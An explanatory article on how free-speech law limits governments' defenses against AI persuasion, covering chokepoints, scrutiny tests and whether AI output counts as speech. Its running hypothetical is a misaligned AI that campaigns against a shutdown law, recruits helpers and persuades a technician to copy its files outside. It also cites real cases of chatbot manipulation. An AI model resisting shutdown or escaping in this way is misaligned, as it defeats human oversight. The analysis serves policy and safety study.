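# Free-speech law and government defenses against AI-generated persuasion

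## What a chokepoint is, and how courts review laws that touch speech

Free-speech law is the set of constitutional and human-rights rules that limit how far a government may restrict what people say, publish, read and hear. In the United States, its main source is the First Amendment, which bars laws "abridging the freedom of speech". In Europe, it rests on the European Convention on Human Rights and, within the European Union, also on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Courts developed these rules in cases about pamphlets, pickets, newspapers and broadcasts. The same rules now limit what a government may do about text, images and conversation that artificial intelligence (AI) produces, including conversation meant to persuade.

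AI safety researchers have a particular reason to care about AI persuasion, because a misaligned system, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could use it. Small cases of misalignment are common. The law professor Peter Salib, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), describes a system whose trainers rewarded it for raising the base of a red block, hoping it would learn to stack the block on a blue one. It flipped the red block upside down instead. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a journalist that it was in love with him and tried to convince him that he did not love his wife. Nobody intended that, and it did little damage. A far more capable system that sought power could do much more harm with the same kind of persuasion.

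Biotechnology, hacking and persuasion are three routes to power that recur in this debate. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, an online exchange about a scenario in which a misaligned AI takes over, discusses all three. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that an AI's success with them is "far from a slam dunk", largely because defensive technology would improve too. A critic in the exchange answers that the defensive technology would come from AI systems, and that the best of those systems might be working together for the attacker. Governments also have an older defense, which is to guard the steps an attacker cannot avoid.

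### Chokepoints on the three routes

A chokepoint is a step that an attack must pass through and that a few actors control, so closing it stops the attack. A step that attackers can bypass is not a chokepoint. Neither is one that thousands of independent parties control, because a defender would have to persuade or compel all of them.

Biological weapons are the textbook case of a chokepoint. An AI system can design a dangerous virus, but someone must then turn the sequence into a molecule, and most people do that by ordering DNA from a company. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) calls this synthesis step the natural place for a safeguard. Control over it is fairly concentrated. One industry body, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, represents about 80% of commercial capacity, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

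For cyberattacks, the equivalent step is access to the target's software. A hacker, human or machine, has to reach a system before breaking in, and the system's operator decides who can reach it. Salib mentions the bluntest version, a rule that certain critical systems must stay off the internet. If a power company keeps its control system offline, no one can reach it over the internet.

Large-scale persuasion runs through platforms and AI services, and a handful of companies hold most of the audience. TikTok alone had more than 170 million users in the United States when Congress acted against it, and in 2023 those users uploaded more than 5.5 billion videos, which were viewed over 13 trillion times. The law at issue in the Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) shows how a government can close such a channel. It put pressure on the firms that keep any app running by making it unlawful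 for them to provide services that "distribute, maintain, or update" TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. AI services are weaker chokepoints. The blog Educated Guesswork rates the guardrails on hosted models, which people can use only through a company's servers, as modestly effective, and points out that sophisticated users can switch to open models that they run themselves. A misaligned AI that had copied itself to outside servers would also be free of a hosting company's filter.

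A gatekeeper that controls a chokepoint must also tell hostile traffic from ordinary traffic. DNA companies have often screened orders by comparing them with known hazardous sequences, but AI-assisted design can now produce sequences that look quite different and do the same harm. Simply disguising an order also works. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes a 2023 MIT study in which 12 of the consortium's 13 members filled orders that the researchers had disguised. Sorting persuasion also raises a legal problem, because the traffic is speech. A government that orders a platform to remove some of it must specify which speech to remove, and the wording it chooses largely determines how strictly a court will review the order.

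Suppose an AI system learns that a legislature is about to pass a law that would shut it down. Against its developer's wishes, it opens thousands of social-media accounts and argues against the bill. It also talks to people in private chats and recruits some of them as helpers. Some of its arguments may be good, and the campaign need not involve any false claims, threats or crimes. A citizen who posted the same words would be engaging in political speech. The Congressional Research Service's *The First Amendment* (2024), a short guide from the research arm of the US Congress, puts political speech at the core of what the Amendment protects.

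### Whom the First Amendment binds

The First Amendment names only Congress but binds all government actors, as Goldman notes in *The United States Approach to Platform Regulation*. Private companies can generally remove what they like. The conservative commentator Dennis Prager sued YouTube for limiting access to his videos, arguing that the company had violated the First Amendment. According to Keller in *Who Do You Sue?*, such claims have consistently failed.

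So in the shutdown case, the developer may switch off its system and the platforms may delete the accounts without raising a First Amendment problem. Deleting the accounts raises a constitutional question if a statute requires it or an official coerces the platform into it.

A court will then ask whether the government is regulating speech at all. The Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024) treats speech as a broad category that includes the written and spoken word, images, and the acts of creating and spreading them. A law that mainly restricts conduct with no expressive element may escape First Amendment review. Scholars dispute whether an AI system's output is anybody's protected speech, and Salib argues that it is not. The tests below matter most if AI output is protected.

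### Content, viewpoint and the levels of scrutiny

Much of American free-speech law depends on whether a law is content-based or content-neutral. A content-based law applies to speech because of its topic or message. The Supreme Court's stock example is a statute that banned picketing outside homes but exempted peaceful labor picketing, so the police had to read the signs to know whom to arrest. A content-neutral law applies whatever the message, like a limit on the volume of music at a park bandshell. A law with neutral wording still counts as content-based if the government adopted it because it disagreed with the message. In the shutdown case, a ban on AI-written posts about pending legislation would be content-based, while a cap on the number of accounts one operator may run looks neutral.

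A law that singles out AI systems as speakers is harder to classify. In the TikTok case, the Supreme Court restated its rule for laws that treat some speakers worse than others. Strict review applies when the choice of speaker reflects a preference about content, but not when some special characteristic of the speaker justifies the difference. The level of review would then depend largely on whether lawmakers could justify the law by a characteristic of AI systems unrelated to the opinions they express, such as their speed or their ability to pose as a crowd.

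The justices regard viewpoint discrimination, which restricts one side of a question while allowing the other, as the worst form of content regulation. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the Supreme Court reviewed a Colorado law that barred licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity but expressly let them support identity exploration or gender transition. Kaley Chiles, a counselor, sued. The state argued that her work was treatment, and two lower courts accepted that the law mostly governed professional conduct. In an 8–1 opinion by Justice Gorsuch, the Court reversed and sent the case back for stricter review, because Chiles only talks with her clients and the law let her express one view but not its opposite.

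A legislature cannot exempt a law from court review by relabeling AI advocacy as "manipulation" or "unsafe output". A rule against AI posts that oppose the shutdown bill, but not those that support it, would plainly be viewpoint discrimination. Even-handed drafting might help somewhat. *Chiles v. Salazar (2026)*, an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University, reports that Justice Kagan wrote separately to say that a law covering the whole topic without taking sides would have made a closer case.

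Once a court has classified the law, it applies one of three tests.

| Level of review | Laws it usually covers | What it takes to uphold the law | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Content-based laws | A compelling interest, and no less restrictive way to serve it | The law falls |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Content-neutral laws and, in a slightly different form, most limits on advertising | An important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and no substantially greater burden on speech than necessary | Hard to predict |
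| Rational basis | Laws on non-expressive conduct, or on unprotected speech alone | Any conceivable rational ground | The law stands |

The level of scrutiny can determine whether a law survives. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), three courts each applied a different level to the same Texas law, which required websites with a large share of sexual material harmful to minors to check that their visitors were adults. The trial court applied strict scrutiny. It accepted that protecting children was a compelling interest, but found that the state could have encouraged parents to install filtering software instead, and it blocked the law. The appeals court asked only for a rational basis and lifted the block. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny, because the law burdened adults' speech only incidentally, and upheld it by six votes to three. Under that test a state need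 not choose the least restrictive means, so the filtering alternative did not defeat the law.

A law can survive strict scrutiny. In the TikTok case, a federal appeals court assumed that strict scrutiny applied and upheld the law on national-security grounds. The Supreme Court held that intermediate scrutiny was enough, because the government's worry about China collecting Americans' data was unrelated to any message on the app. The justices stressed that their ruling was narrow.

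The government must also show that the harm is real and not merely conjectural, which may be difficult if it wants to act early. According to the Congressional Research Service's longer guide, a preventive restriction must address "what is in fact a serious problem", and a takeover by persuasion has never happened. However, the justices in the TikTok case deferred to Congress's prediction of what China might do with the data, although the company's lawyers called it unlikely. Lawmakers would have a stronger case if they could document smaller incidents of AI systems campaigning for themselves than if they had only a hypothetical scenario.

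A prior restraint forbids speech before it happens or requires a speaker to get official permission first, as printers had to do in 16th- and 17th-century England. Courts apply a heavy presumption that such restraints are invalid. In 1971, the Nixon administration tried to stop newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court held that it had not met its burden of justifying the restraint. A statute that required an AI company to clear its system's political posts with an agency before release would face the same presumption. The government can overcome the presumption, especially where the agency must go promptly to a court and prove its case.

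### Speech with less protection

Governments may punish a few kinds of speech because of what the speaker says. The ones most relevant to persuasion, with the tests as the Congressional Research Service gives them, are these:

- Incitement: speech directed to producing imminent lawless action and likely to produce it.
- Fraud: a knowingly false statement of an important fact, meant to mislead a listener who relies on it or suffers from it.
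- Defamation: a false statement of fact about a person. A public figure must also prove that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.
- True threats: a serious expression of intent to commit unlawful violence, by a speaker who at least recklessly ignores how others will take it.
- Speech integral to a crime: words that are part of the offense, as in conspiracy or in asking someone to commit a crime.

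The usual list also includes obscenity, "fighting words" and child sexual abuse material. The Supreme Court has been reluctant to extend the list, declining to add violent entertainment or depictions of animal cruelty and rejecting a general exception for false statements.

Little of the imagined campaign fits these exceptions. If the AI asks a helper to break into a data center, the government may punish that as solicitation, but a request to phone a senator is ordinary politics, whatever the AI's motive. Salib adds that several of these tests depend on the speaker's state of mind, and that it is unclear what a prosecutor would have to prove about a machine's.

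### The European test

European courts also protect free expression but review limits on it differently. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows a state to limit expression on three conditions. The limit must have a basis in law that is clear enough for people to foresee its effects. It must serve one of the aims the article lists, which include national security, public safety, the prevention of crime and the rights of others. And it must be "necessary in a democratic society", which in practice means that the burden on expression must be proportionate to the aim. Article 52 of the EU Charter sets a similar test for limits under EU law and adds that they must respect the essence of the right. Judges weigh each limit on its facts, without a near-automatic presumption against laws that regulate speech by its content. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights upheld the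 United Kingdom's ban on paid political advertising on television and radio by nine votes to eight. An American court would have applied strict scrutiny and very probably struck the ban down.

### The claim to test

A company that refuses a suspicious DNA order or takes a control system offline doesn't silence anyone in any obvious sense, but removing an argument from a platform does, or at least keeps the argument from people who might have wanted to read it. Because its chokepoints carry protected speech, persuasion may be harder to defend against than hacking or weapons. It would be inherently harder only if free-speech law ruled out every effective way of closing those chokepoints, including ways that don't depend on the message, and left defenses against hacking and weapons largely alone.

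## Whether AI output counts as protected speech

A law that blocks persuasive messages at a chokepoint limits free speech only if someone has a free-speech right in those messages. A citizen who posts an argument has that right, but when an AI system writes the argument, the possible holders are the system, the company that built it, the person who prompted it and the people who read it. Scholars disagree about which of them has a claim, and one of the first American judges to face the question declined to decide it.

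Salib argues that a message counts as protected speech only if it comes from a speaker who has First Amendment rights. He considers each possible speaker of AI output, rejects them all, and concludes that AI output is never protected speech. In his view, readers and users keep some protection, but it is weaker and leaves the government fairly free to regulate. He says his position goes against most earlier scholarship, and nearly every step of his argument is disputed.

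### The AI system itself

In 2016 the law professors Toni Massaro and Helen Norton argued that sufficiently independent "computer speakers" could have speech rights of their own. Such machines would add ideas to public debate and help people find the truth, and if the machines ever had desires or emotions, they might have selves to express. The text of the First Amendment leaves room for this idea. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) points out that the amendment doesn't contain the words "human" or "person", and that the Supreme Court has already extended speech rights to corporations.

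Salib answers that Belgians also have ideas and selves to express, yet under Supreme Court precedent they have no First Amendment rights while abroad. In 1983 a federal appeals court also rejected a free-speech claim on behalf of a nonhuman, a "talking" cat named Blackie, because a cat is not a person. Software speakers would also raise new questions, such as how to count a model that can make endless, almost free copies of itself.

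Hardly anyone in the current debate claims that AI programs have speech rights of their own. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023) defend protection for what AI programs produce, but they accept that the programs have no constitutional rights and, as far as anyone can tell, "no self to express". An AI that campaigns against its own shutdown therefore has no First Amendment claim of its own, and any challenge has to come from a person or a company.

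### The developer

Volokh and colleagues compare an AI company with a publisher. A newspaper decides whom to hire and what to print. An AI company similarly decides what text to train a model on, pays people to rate the model's answers, and adjusts the model toward the answers they prefer. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the technology think tank TechFreedom, takes the comparison further. He relies on the right of editorial control, which is the right to select and arrange material into a larger expressive product. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the Supreme Court extended this right to social-media feeds. Barthold's best evidence is the public's reaction in early 2024, when Google's image generator, Gemini, produced Black Nazis and Asian Vikings and people blamed Google. He reasons that nobody would have cared about the pictures if Google had expressed nothing through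 them.

Salib objects that a speaker needs something to say. The designer of the video game *Papers, Please*, in which the player works as a border agent for a totalitarian state, built it to convey a message about how ordinary people take part in evil. Companies that build general-purpose models instead want a system that can produce nearly anything. GPT-4 could describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, a subject on which OpenAI's engineers presumably have no views. Models also produce statements their makers disagree with, and the makers don't consider this a failure. Salib argues that training doesn't change this because it instills broad values, much as a mother teaches a child to be kind. If the child then says she loves Aunt Jennifer, whom her mother can't stand, no one takes this for the mother's opinion.

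In Salib's reading of the cases, a corporation has speech rights only on behalf of the people who make it up, so it can't claim protection for AI output that none of those people could claim as their own speech.

Barthold has a good answer to the demand that speech convey a particular message. In *Hurley* (1995), the organizers of Boston's St. Patrick's Day parade let almost anyone march but kept out a gay, lesbian and bisexual group. The Supreme Court ruled for the organizers, even though they had combined many voices without editing what each expressed. A library has no single message, and nobody on its staff knows everything in it, but a law that purged its shelves would raise a First Amendment problem.

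But the comparison is limited, because a parade organizer admits each group and a librarian acquires each book, while a developer approves none of the sentences its model writes. Volokh and colleagues concede that models generate text that the company's staff "have not necessarily written or even seen", call the developer's claim a hard question, and base their argument on the rights of users.

### Barrett's question and the Garcia case

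Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar doubt in a separate opinion in *Moody*. If a platform's owners decide to remove posts promoting a particular candidate and use AI to find them, the software is carrying out a human choice, which the First Amendment protects. But the owners might instead "hand the reins to an AI tool", telling it to remove hateful content and leaving it to work out what is hateful. Barrett asked whether any human has made an expressive choice in that case, and did not answer. She wrote only for herself, and about AI that takes posts down, not AI that writes them.

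A year later a trial judge applied the idea to a chatbot. A teenage boy had killed himself after long exchanges with a character modeled on a queen from *Game of Thrones*, and his mother sued the company behind it, Character Technologies. The company asked the court to throw out the case on First Amendment grounds, but Judge Anne Conway refused in May 2025. She drew on Barrett's opinion and wrote that the company had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". She was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech".

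The order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* decided only that the lawsuit could go forward. Judge Conway did not hold that chatbot output is unprotected, and one trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts. According to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from the free-speech advocacy group FIRE, the company asked for permission to appeal immediately, and FIRE filed a brief in support, arguing that the question of protection mattered far beyond this lawsuit. The parties later settled, so the case left open whether chatbot output is protected.

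Judges have also disagreed about algorithms that rank other people's posts. Barthold lists two more social-media rulings from 2025 that drew on Barrett's opinion, one from the federal appeals court for the western states and one from a North Carolina court. He thinks those judges mistook her questions for a rule. In contrast, another federal appeals court treated TikTok's automated recommendations as TikTok's own speech in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), as Brown (2026) describes in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*.

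Barthold also disputes that a chatbot is merely a product. Barthold argues that books and films are products too, and that a government that could regulate their contents for safety could regulate any message it liked. In *Chiles v. Salazar*, the Supreme Court similarly refused to treat a counselor's talk as mere conduct.

### The user

People use AI systems to write, and the First Amendment has long covered the tools of writing. Volokh and colleagues cite the printing press and cameras as examples. Several federal appeals courts have recognized a right to film police officers in public, because the footage lets the person who shot it say something later. Cass Sunstein, another law professor, calls AI a person's instrument, so that banning its output bans that person's speech. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* treats model text as an amplified form of human speech, even when a user has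 software publish on their behalf. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) argues that AI-generated posts, images and reviews qualify only insofar as they bear on democratic self-government. Political posts would easily meet that condition.

Salib imagines Amber challenging her friend Betty to write a haiku about fettuccine alfredo. The poem is Betty's, and so is any mistake in the recipe. Betty stands for GPT-4, which wrote the haiku. A person who prompts a model is, like Amber, a listener rather than a speaker. If Amber likes the haiku and walks down the street chanting it, she adopts it as her own speech. Someone who asks a model for a political slogan, reads it and posts it does the same.

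Salib therefore concludes that a law can restrict what a model generates without regulating the user's speech, although a law against posting the output would regulate it. He compares this to leaks. The government may punish an official for leaking a document, but once a newspaper has the document, an order not to print it restricts the newspaper's own speech. The distinction works well for a single dangerous recipe, but it is less convincing for ordinary writing, where people draft and revise back and forth with the model and a limit on what it may suggest shapes what they end up saying.

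Salib gives AI some protection as a tool. Loudspeakers and television cables are not speech, but speakers need them, and courts review laws on them under intermediate scrutiny. Volokh and colleagues would instead give AI the full protection that the internet receives. Under Salib's approach, a law may refer to content as long as its justification is unrelated to that content. His model is *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), in which the Supreme Court upheld a zoning law for adult cinemas because the city wanted to prevent crime around them rather than to restrict what the films expressed. A ban on AI output that helps someone make a nerve agent would follow the same reasoning, because its purpose is to prevent deaths.

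Persuasion fits this structure badly. If an AI's arguments against a shutdown bill do harm, they do it by convincing readers, so a government that restricts them for that reason is restricting them because of their message. It would need a ground other than the message, such as the number of fake accounts, the concealment of who is behind them, or the absence of any human in control.

### The listener

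Those who want to protect AI output rely mainly on the right to receive information. Volokh and colleagues note that the First Amendment protects "speech", not just speakers. If free speech serves self-government and the search for truth, it does so for people who weigh arguments as well as those who make them. The speaker needn't have any rights. Courts have said that the dead have none, yet readers plainly have a protected interest in Aristotle and Machiavelli.

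The leading precedent is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). Congress had told the Post Office to hold back communist political propaganda mailed from abroad unless the addressee returned a postcard asking for it. Corliss Lamont, who wanted a copy of the *Peking Review*, sued. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement as a limit on the addressee's First Amendment rights. In a concurrence, Justice Brennan wrote that it was unclear whether the Amendment protected a foreign government's propaganda at all, but that recipients had a right to receive it either way.

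The case closely resembles AI persuasion. The sender's own claim to First Amendment protection was doubtful at best, the material was hostile political argument, and Congress had required readers to request it rather than banning it. Barthold adds *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Court refused to let Los Angeles punish a bookseller for having an obscene book without showing that he knew its contents. Such a rule would lead booksellers to stock fewer books, and the public would lose access to lawful ones. A government therefore can't get around readers' rights by regulating only the AI company.

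Salib accepts that listeners have rights but thinks those rights are much weaker when the speaker has none. He relies on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972). Stanford had invited Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist, to speak, and the government denied him a visa under a statute that excluded advocates of world communism. Such a rule would almost certainly have failed if applied to a speaker with First Amendment rights. The Court accepted that American professors had an interest in hearing Mandel but upheld the exclusion, requiring only a "legitimate and bona fide" reason.

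Sunstein reads *Mandel* as an immigration case with little to teach about listeners. Salib responds with two other cases. In *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), also an immigration case, the government could not deport a foreign union organizer for his publications, because he already lived in the United States and so had speech rights of his own. *Pell v. Procunier* (1974) did not involve immigration. California let prison officials refuse journalists' requests to interview particular inmates face to face. The inmates had no right to such interviews, and the Court accepted the officials' explanation that press attention turned some prisoners into celebrities who caused trouble. Only the listeners had rights in *Mandel* and *Pell*, and they lost both cases.

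That leaves *Lamont*, which Salib explains as a case about privacy, because the postcard made people identify themselves as readers of communist material. This is the weakest step in his argument. The Court said it was protecting the addressee's First Amendment rights, and Brennan said so even more directly. *Mandel* and *Pell* also differ from AI posts, because in both cases the government denied access to a person but not to that person's writing. Mandel's writings were not banned, and prisoners could still send letters. An AI's posts look more like the *Peking Review*, the magazine in *Lamont*, than like a visit. Even so, Barthold does not claim *Mandel* for his side and calls it "a wash".

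The election cases give Salib's side a little more support. A federal court upheld a ban on campaign contributions and spending by certain noncitizens in *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), and the Supreme Court affirmed, though some voters may have wanted to hear from them. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, concludes that having listeners is not always enough to protect speech. Volokh and colleagues reply that special rules govern foreigners' part in elections. That distinction might matter if the AI tried to defeat the bill's sponsors at the polls instead of arguing against the bill.

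Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) raise a more radical objection in *Intentionally Unintentional*, arguing that a language model's output is not speech because the model predicts plausible next words and intends nothing by them. On their view, users have at most a weak right to receive that output. They limit the claim to general-purpose models and allow that some protection may apply as developers direct a model toward particular output. Volokh and colleagues argue that the value of the text lies in what the reader gets from it, whether or not anyone meant it.

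The argument from intention is also weakest in the shutdown case, because an AI that writes thousands of posts to stop a particular law is at least behaving as if it meant to persuade someone. If an AI does one day express itself on purpose, Atkinson and colleagues fall back on the claim that only humans have First Amendment rights. But that is Salib's argument about the speaker, and it does not address *Lamont*.

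### A test based on human contribution

Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, would settle these cases on the threshold question of whether AI output is protected speech. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, she borrows a test from copyright law. Steven Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture with his AI system as its sole author. The Copyright Office refused, and in 2025 a federal appeals court agreed that an author must be human. Crawford imagines Thaler telling the same kind of system to "take down all politicians who want to regulate AI" and letting it do the rest.

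Her test has two parts. A court would first look for a human expressive contribution, as the Supreme Court did in 1884, when it held that a photographer was the author of a portrait of Oscar Wilde because he had posed Wilde and chosen the costume. It would then ask how predictably the output followed from that contribution. A digital paintbrush does roughly what the artist's hand does, while a model's answer to a prompt may surprise the person who wrote the prompt. Crawford works through four scenarios:

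- A journalist drafts an opinion piece and uses AI to tighten the prose and suggest headlines. She passes as a speaker.
- An artist runs hundreds of prompts and arranges the results into one work. Only the selection and arrangement pass.
- A campaign operative sends out a swarm of autonomous agents to write, post and refine thousands of messages, and contributes to none of them in particular. This fails.
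- A website that imitates local news publishes hundreds of AI-written articles a day with token human review. Courts would presume that it fails, unless its reviewers made meaningful editorial choices.

Crawford would give people the benefit of the doubt in close cases. Someone who can show chat logs or successive drafts would count as a speaker unless the other side proved otherwise. If the output appears faster than any human could oversee, the person would be presumed not to be a speaker.

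The swarm is the most debatable of the four. The operative chose a side and a goal, and in Barrett's example, a human decision to act against a particular candidate's posts remained protected when software carried it out. Much would depend on how specific the instructions were. Barthold, who was writing about Barrett and Conway, thinks courts can't draw such lines at all. Jackson Pollock did not know where every drop of paint would land, and an editor may run a piece on a hunch or as a favor to a friend.

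Crawford responds to the listener's claim by noting that the cases on the right to receive information, including *Lamont*, involved human speakers whose words the government was keeping from a human audience. People may enjoy whale song, she writes, without having a constitutional right to it. She cites a case brought by the animal-rights group PETA, in which the court ruled that the right did not extend to the vocalizations and gestures of captive rhesus macaques. She also argues that limiting copyright to human authors has not defeated its purpose of promoting progress, so limiting the First Amendment to human speakers should be acceptable too.

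The comparison with copyright is flawed because the two rules affect readers differently. Denying a picture copyright lets anyone copy it, so it spreads more freely, whereas denying a text First Amendment protection lets the government suppress it, and readers may lose it altogether. The point about human speakers is stronger. The Court in *Lamont* did not have to consider a text that no human wrote, so neither side can claim that the precedent settles the matter.

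### What each view would mean for the shutdown campaign

The developer in the running example built the system but never wanted the campaign. Barthold writes that human choice anywhere along the chain is enough for protection, "even way, way up", which might cover training a runaway AI. But he also grants that agents could become so far removed from human input that nobody's right of editorial control applies. The second description fits this case better, because a company that has disowned the posts and is trying to switch off their source has no editorial decision to defend. It would have a claim against a law that required every developer to train its models never to criticize AI regulation, because that law would dictate the content of products the company stands behind.

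No user prompted the campaign either, but it still has readers, and Barthold thinks their right to read it is enough to protect it. He claims a right to watch what AI agents post to one another on Moltbook, a social network for bots, just as he may read Russian propaganda on the website of the state broadcaster RT.

If Congress barred AI systems from posting about pending legislation, on either side, without a person's approval, the ban would be content-based. But the test a court applied would depend on whether the posts counted as protected speech.

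| View | Status of the AI's posts | Test for the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Volokh and colleagues; Barthold | Speech that readers have a full right to receive | Strict scrutiny |
| Salib | Speech from a speaker without rights, which readers have a weaker right to hear | A legitimate, good-faith reason |
| Crawford; Atkinson and colleagues | Not speech, or speech with no human speaker | Probably no more than a rational ground |

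The ban would probably be struck down under the view in the first row and upheld under the others. Salib's intermediate test for tools would matter little, since nobody is using the AI as a tool. Even under the first view, Volokh and colleagues allow that AI speech might be open to slightly more regulation in certain situations, perhaps including some disclosure rules.

Salib's argument also has limits. A ban only on posts opposing the bill would be in doubt, since he admits that *Mandel* may be exceptional in upholding a rule against one viewpoint. For deceptive output, he advises lawmakers to regulate factual accuracy but not opinions, which would not reach a campaign that made no false claims. But he also says legislatures may address the danger of output that directs autonomous systems toward goals that conflict with human safety. His argument would support a law aimed at AI systems acting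 outside anyone's control better than one aimed at what those systems argue.

Barthold considers an AI that wants to manipulate people, but sets it aside as too speculative to shape the law. He compares it with the chance that a film villain might secretly take over every newspaper, and warns that a government with more power over speech would be a better tool for such an AI to seize. The warning deserves weight, since officials could misuse the same power without an AI's help. But the shutdown case requires only a system that argues on its own behalf, not superhuman persuasion, and something like that has already happened on a small scale. Crawford cites a March 2026 report by the news site 404 Media about an AI agent that wrote angry blog posts after Wikipedia banned it from creating articles.

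Even on the view most favorable to listeners, someone has to sue. The AI can't, and the developer wouldn't want to. Crawford reads *Murthy v. Missouri* to require that a listener show an interest in particular speech from a particular source, so a general wish to hear from AI systems would not be enough. People who had chatted privately with the AI would have the most concrete claim, and they would include some it had recruited to help it.

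If one of those helpers reads the AI's argument, agrees with it and posts it, Salib regards the post as the helper's own speech, and Crawford's test would at least protect the choice to post it. A government that had lawfully removed all the AI's accounts would still face strict scrutiny if it tried to silence the people the AI had convinced.

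## Laws that restrict persuasive messages

The most direct defense against AI persuasion would be a law that forbids AI systems to persuade. Courts have hardly considered such a law yet, but they have reviewed similar ones, including a ban on counseling that tries to change the client and several state laws against deceptive AI-generated election material.

A law against persuasion is content-based almost by definition. A chatbot that explains a bill and one that argues against it may run on the same servers and cite the same facts, so an official enforcing the law has to read the conversation and judge its purpose. The law will often be viewpoint-based too, because legislators usually worry about particular messages, such as arguments against vaccines or against a bill that would shut down an AI system, and a statute that targets those messages burdens one side of the debate.

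### Talk that tries to change someone

The Colorado counseling law in *Chiles v. Salazar*, which the Supreme Court decided on March 31, 2026, came close to forbidding persuasion in private conversation. Anyone could file a complaint, and a board could then fine the counselor or revoke her license. According to her court complaint, Kaley Chiles, the counselor who sued, begins without goals of her own and works toward those her clients bring. She did not object to the state's ban on physical treatments, so the justices considered only talk therapy.

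Justice Gorsuch rejected Colorado's "treatment" label by pointing to two older cases. In one, California prosecuted a man for disturbing the peace because he wore a jacket with an obscene anti-draft slogan in a courthouse corridor. In the other, the federal government threatened to prosecute lawyers and doctors under a ban on supporting terrorist groups because they wanted to teach such groups how to settle disputes peacefully. Both laws dealt mostly with conduct, but the Court treated them as restrictions on speech in these cases because all that these people did, or planned to do, was communicate.

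The government still won the terrorism case, *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), because the justices accepted that even peaceful training could help a terrorist group. Congress might rely on that ruling to ban people from working under the direction of an AI system that has escaped its developer. But the ruling covered only help coordinated with a terrorist group, and it left people free to argue for the group's cause on their own.

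A government may restrict speech as a side effect of regulating conduct if the speech is bound up with a separate crime, such as an offer to sell contraband, or if the government is regulating an act for reasons unrelated to any message. For example, a city that bans outdoor fires can stop a protester from burning a flag. Colorado's law met neither condition. Chiles's clients could lawfully pursue the changes they wanted, and the state conceded that unlicensed life coaches could give the same advice. The state also objected only to the content of what Chiles said.

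Colorado then pointed out that patients have long been able to sue over bad professional advice. Gorsuch replied that a malpractice plaintiff must prove an injury and show that the professional's breach of duty caused it, which gives honest speakers some protection. Colorado's law punished the conversation whether or not it harmed anyone, and did not let clients consent to it. The Court also refused to combine malpractice, licensing and informed-consent rules into a general power to regulate "substandard care". With such a power, Gorsuch wrote, a state in the 1950s could have banned counselors from telling gay clients that nothing was wrong with them.

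Justice Jackson, the only dissenter, thought the majority had put ordinary medical regulation at risk. Howe (2026), in *Supreme Court sides with therapist in challenge to Colorado's ban*, reports that 25 other states have bans similar to Colorado's and that Jackson warned "no one knows what will happen now". Howe also reads the ruling as a strong hint that Colorado's law will fail on remand.

If Congress barred AI systems from trying to change a user's mind about any political question, the government might defend the ban as a regulation of conduct rather than speech. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, already argues that *Chiles* stops legislatures from treating limits on AI recommendations as rules about "business conduct". That argument goes further than the holding, which concerned a human counselor and a law that favored one viewpoint, but the Court's reasoning about labeling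 speech as conduct gives it some support.

It is less clear whether the ban would also discriminate by viewpoint. In each conversation, the system could agree with the user but not disagree, much as a Colorado counselor could help a client accept an identity but not change it. Across the whole population, though, the ban would protect supporters and opponents of a bill alike, so a court might reason that it restrains both sides equally. Justice Kagan's concurrence would then matter, because she wrote that the Court has sometimes relaxed its review of content-based laws when there was no realistic possibility that officials were suppressing ideas. But she was thinking of rules for doctors' and counselors' offices, and judges would be much less willing to rule out that possibility for a law about politics.

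Chiles's clients had also chosen to talk to her. Strangers contacted by an AI have not made that choice, so a rule limited to unsolicited chats would be easier to defend than one that restricted chats people had chosen to have. But the First Amendment protects canvassers who knock on doors uninvited, so the lack of an invitation would not by itself decide the case.

The malpractice comparison suggests a different kind of law, one that makes companies pay after someone proves an injury. The mother who sued Character Technologies over her son's death brought that kind of claim. Such claims work poorly against political persuasion, because a person who has changed her mind about a bill has not suffered an injury that courts would recognize.

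### Incitement and lies

The First Amendment exceptions for incitement and harmful falsehoods look the most useful against a hostile AI. The incitement test comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the Supreme Court reversed Ohio's conviction of Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader who had spoken of possible "revengeance" against the government in a filmed rally speech. Under the test, speech counts as incitement only if it is intended to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. In 1973 the Court ruled for an antiwar demonstrator who had shouted that the crowd would take the street "later", because he had at most urged lawbreaking at some indefinite future time.

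Suppose an AI spends two months in private chats convincing a data-center technician that switching it off would be a kind of killing. When it then asks the technician to copy its files to an outside server, it solicits a crime, and the government may act on that request. The earlier arguments that made the technician willing to agree were never incitement to imminent lawless action, and a defender who waits for the request may act too late to prevent the copying.

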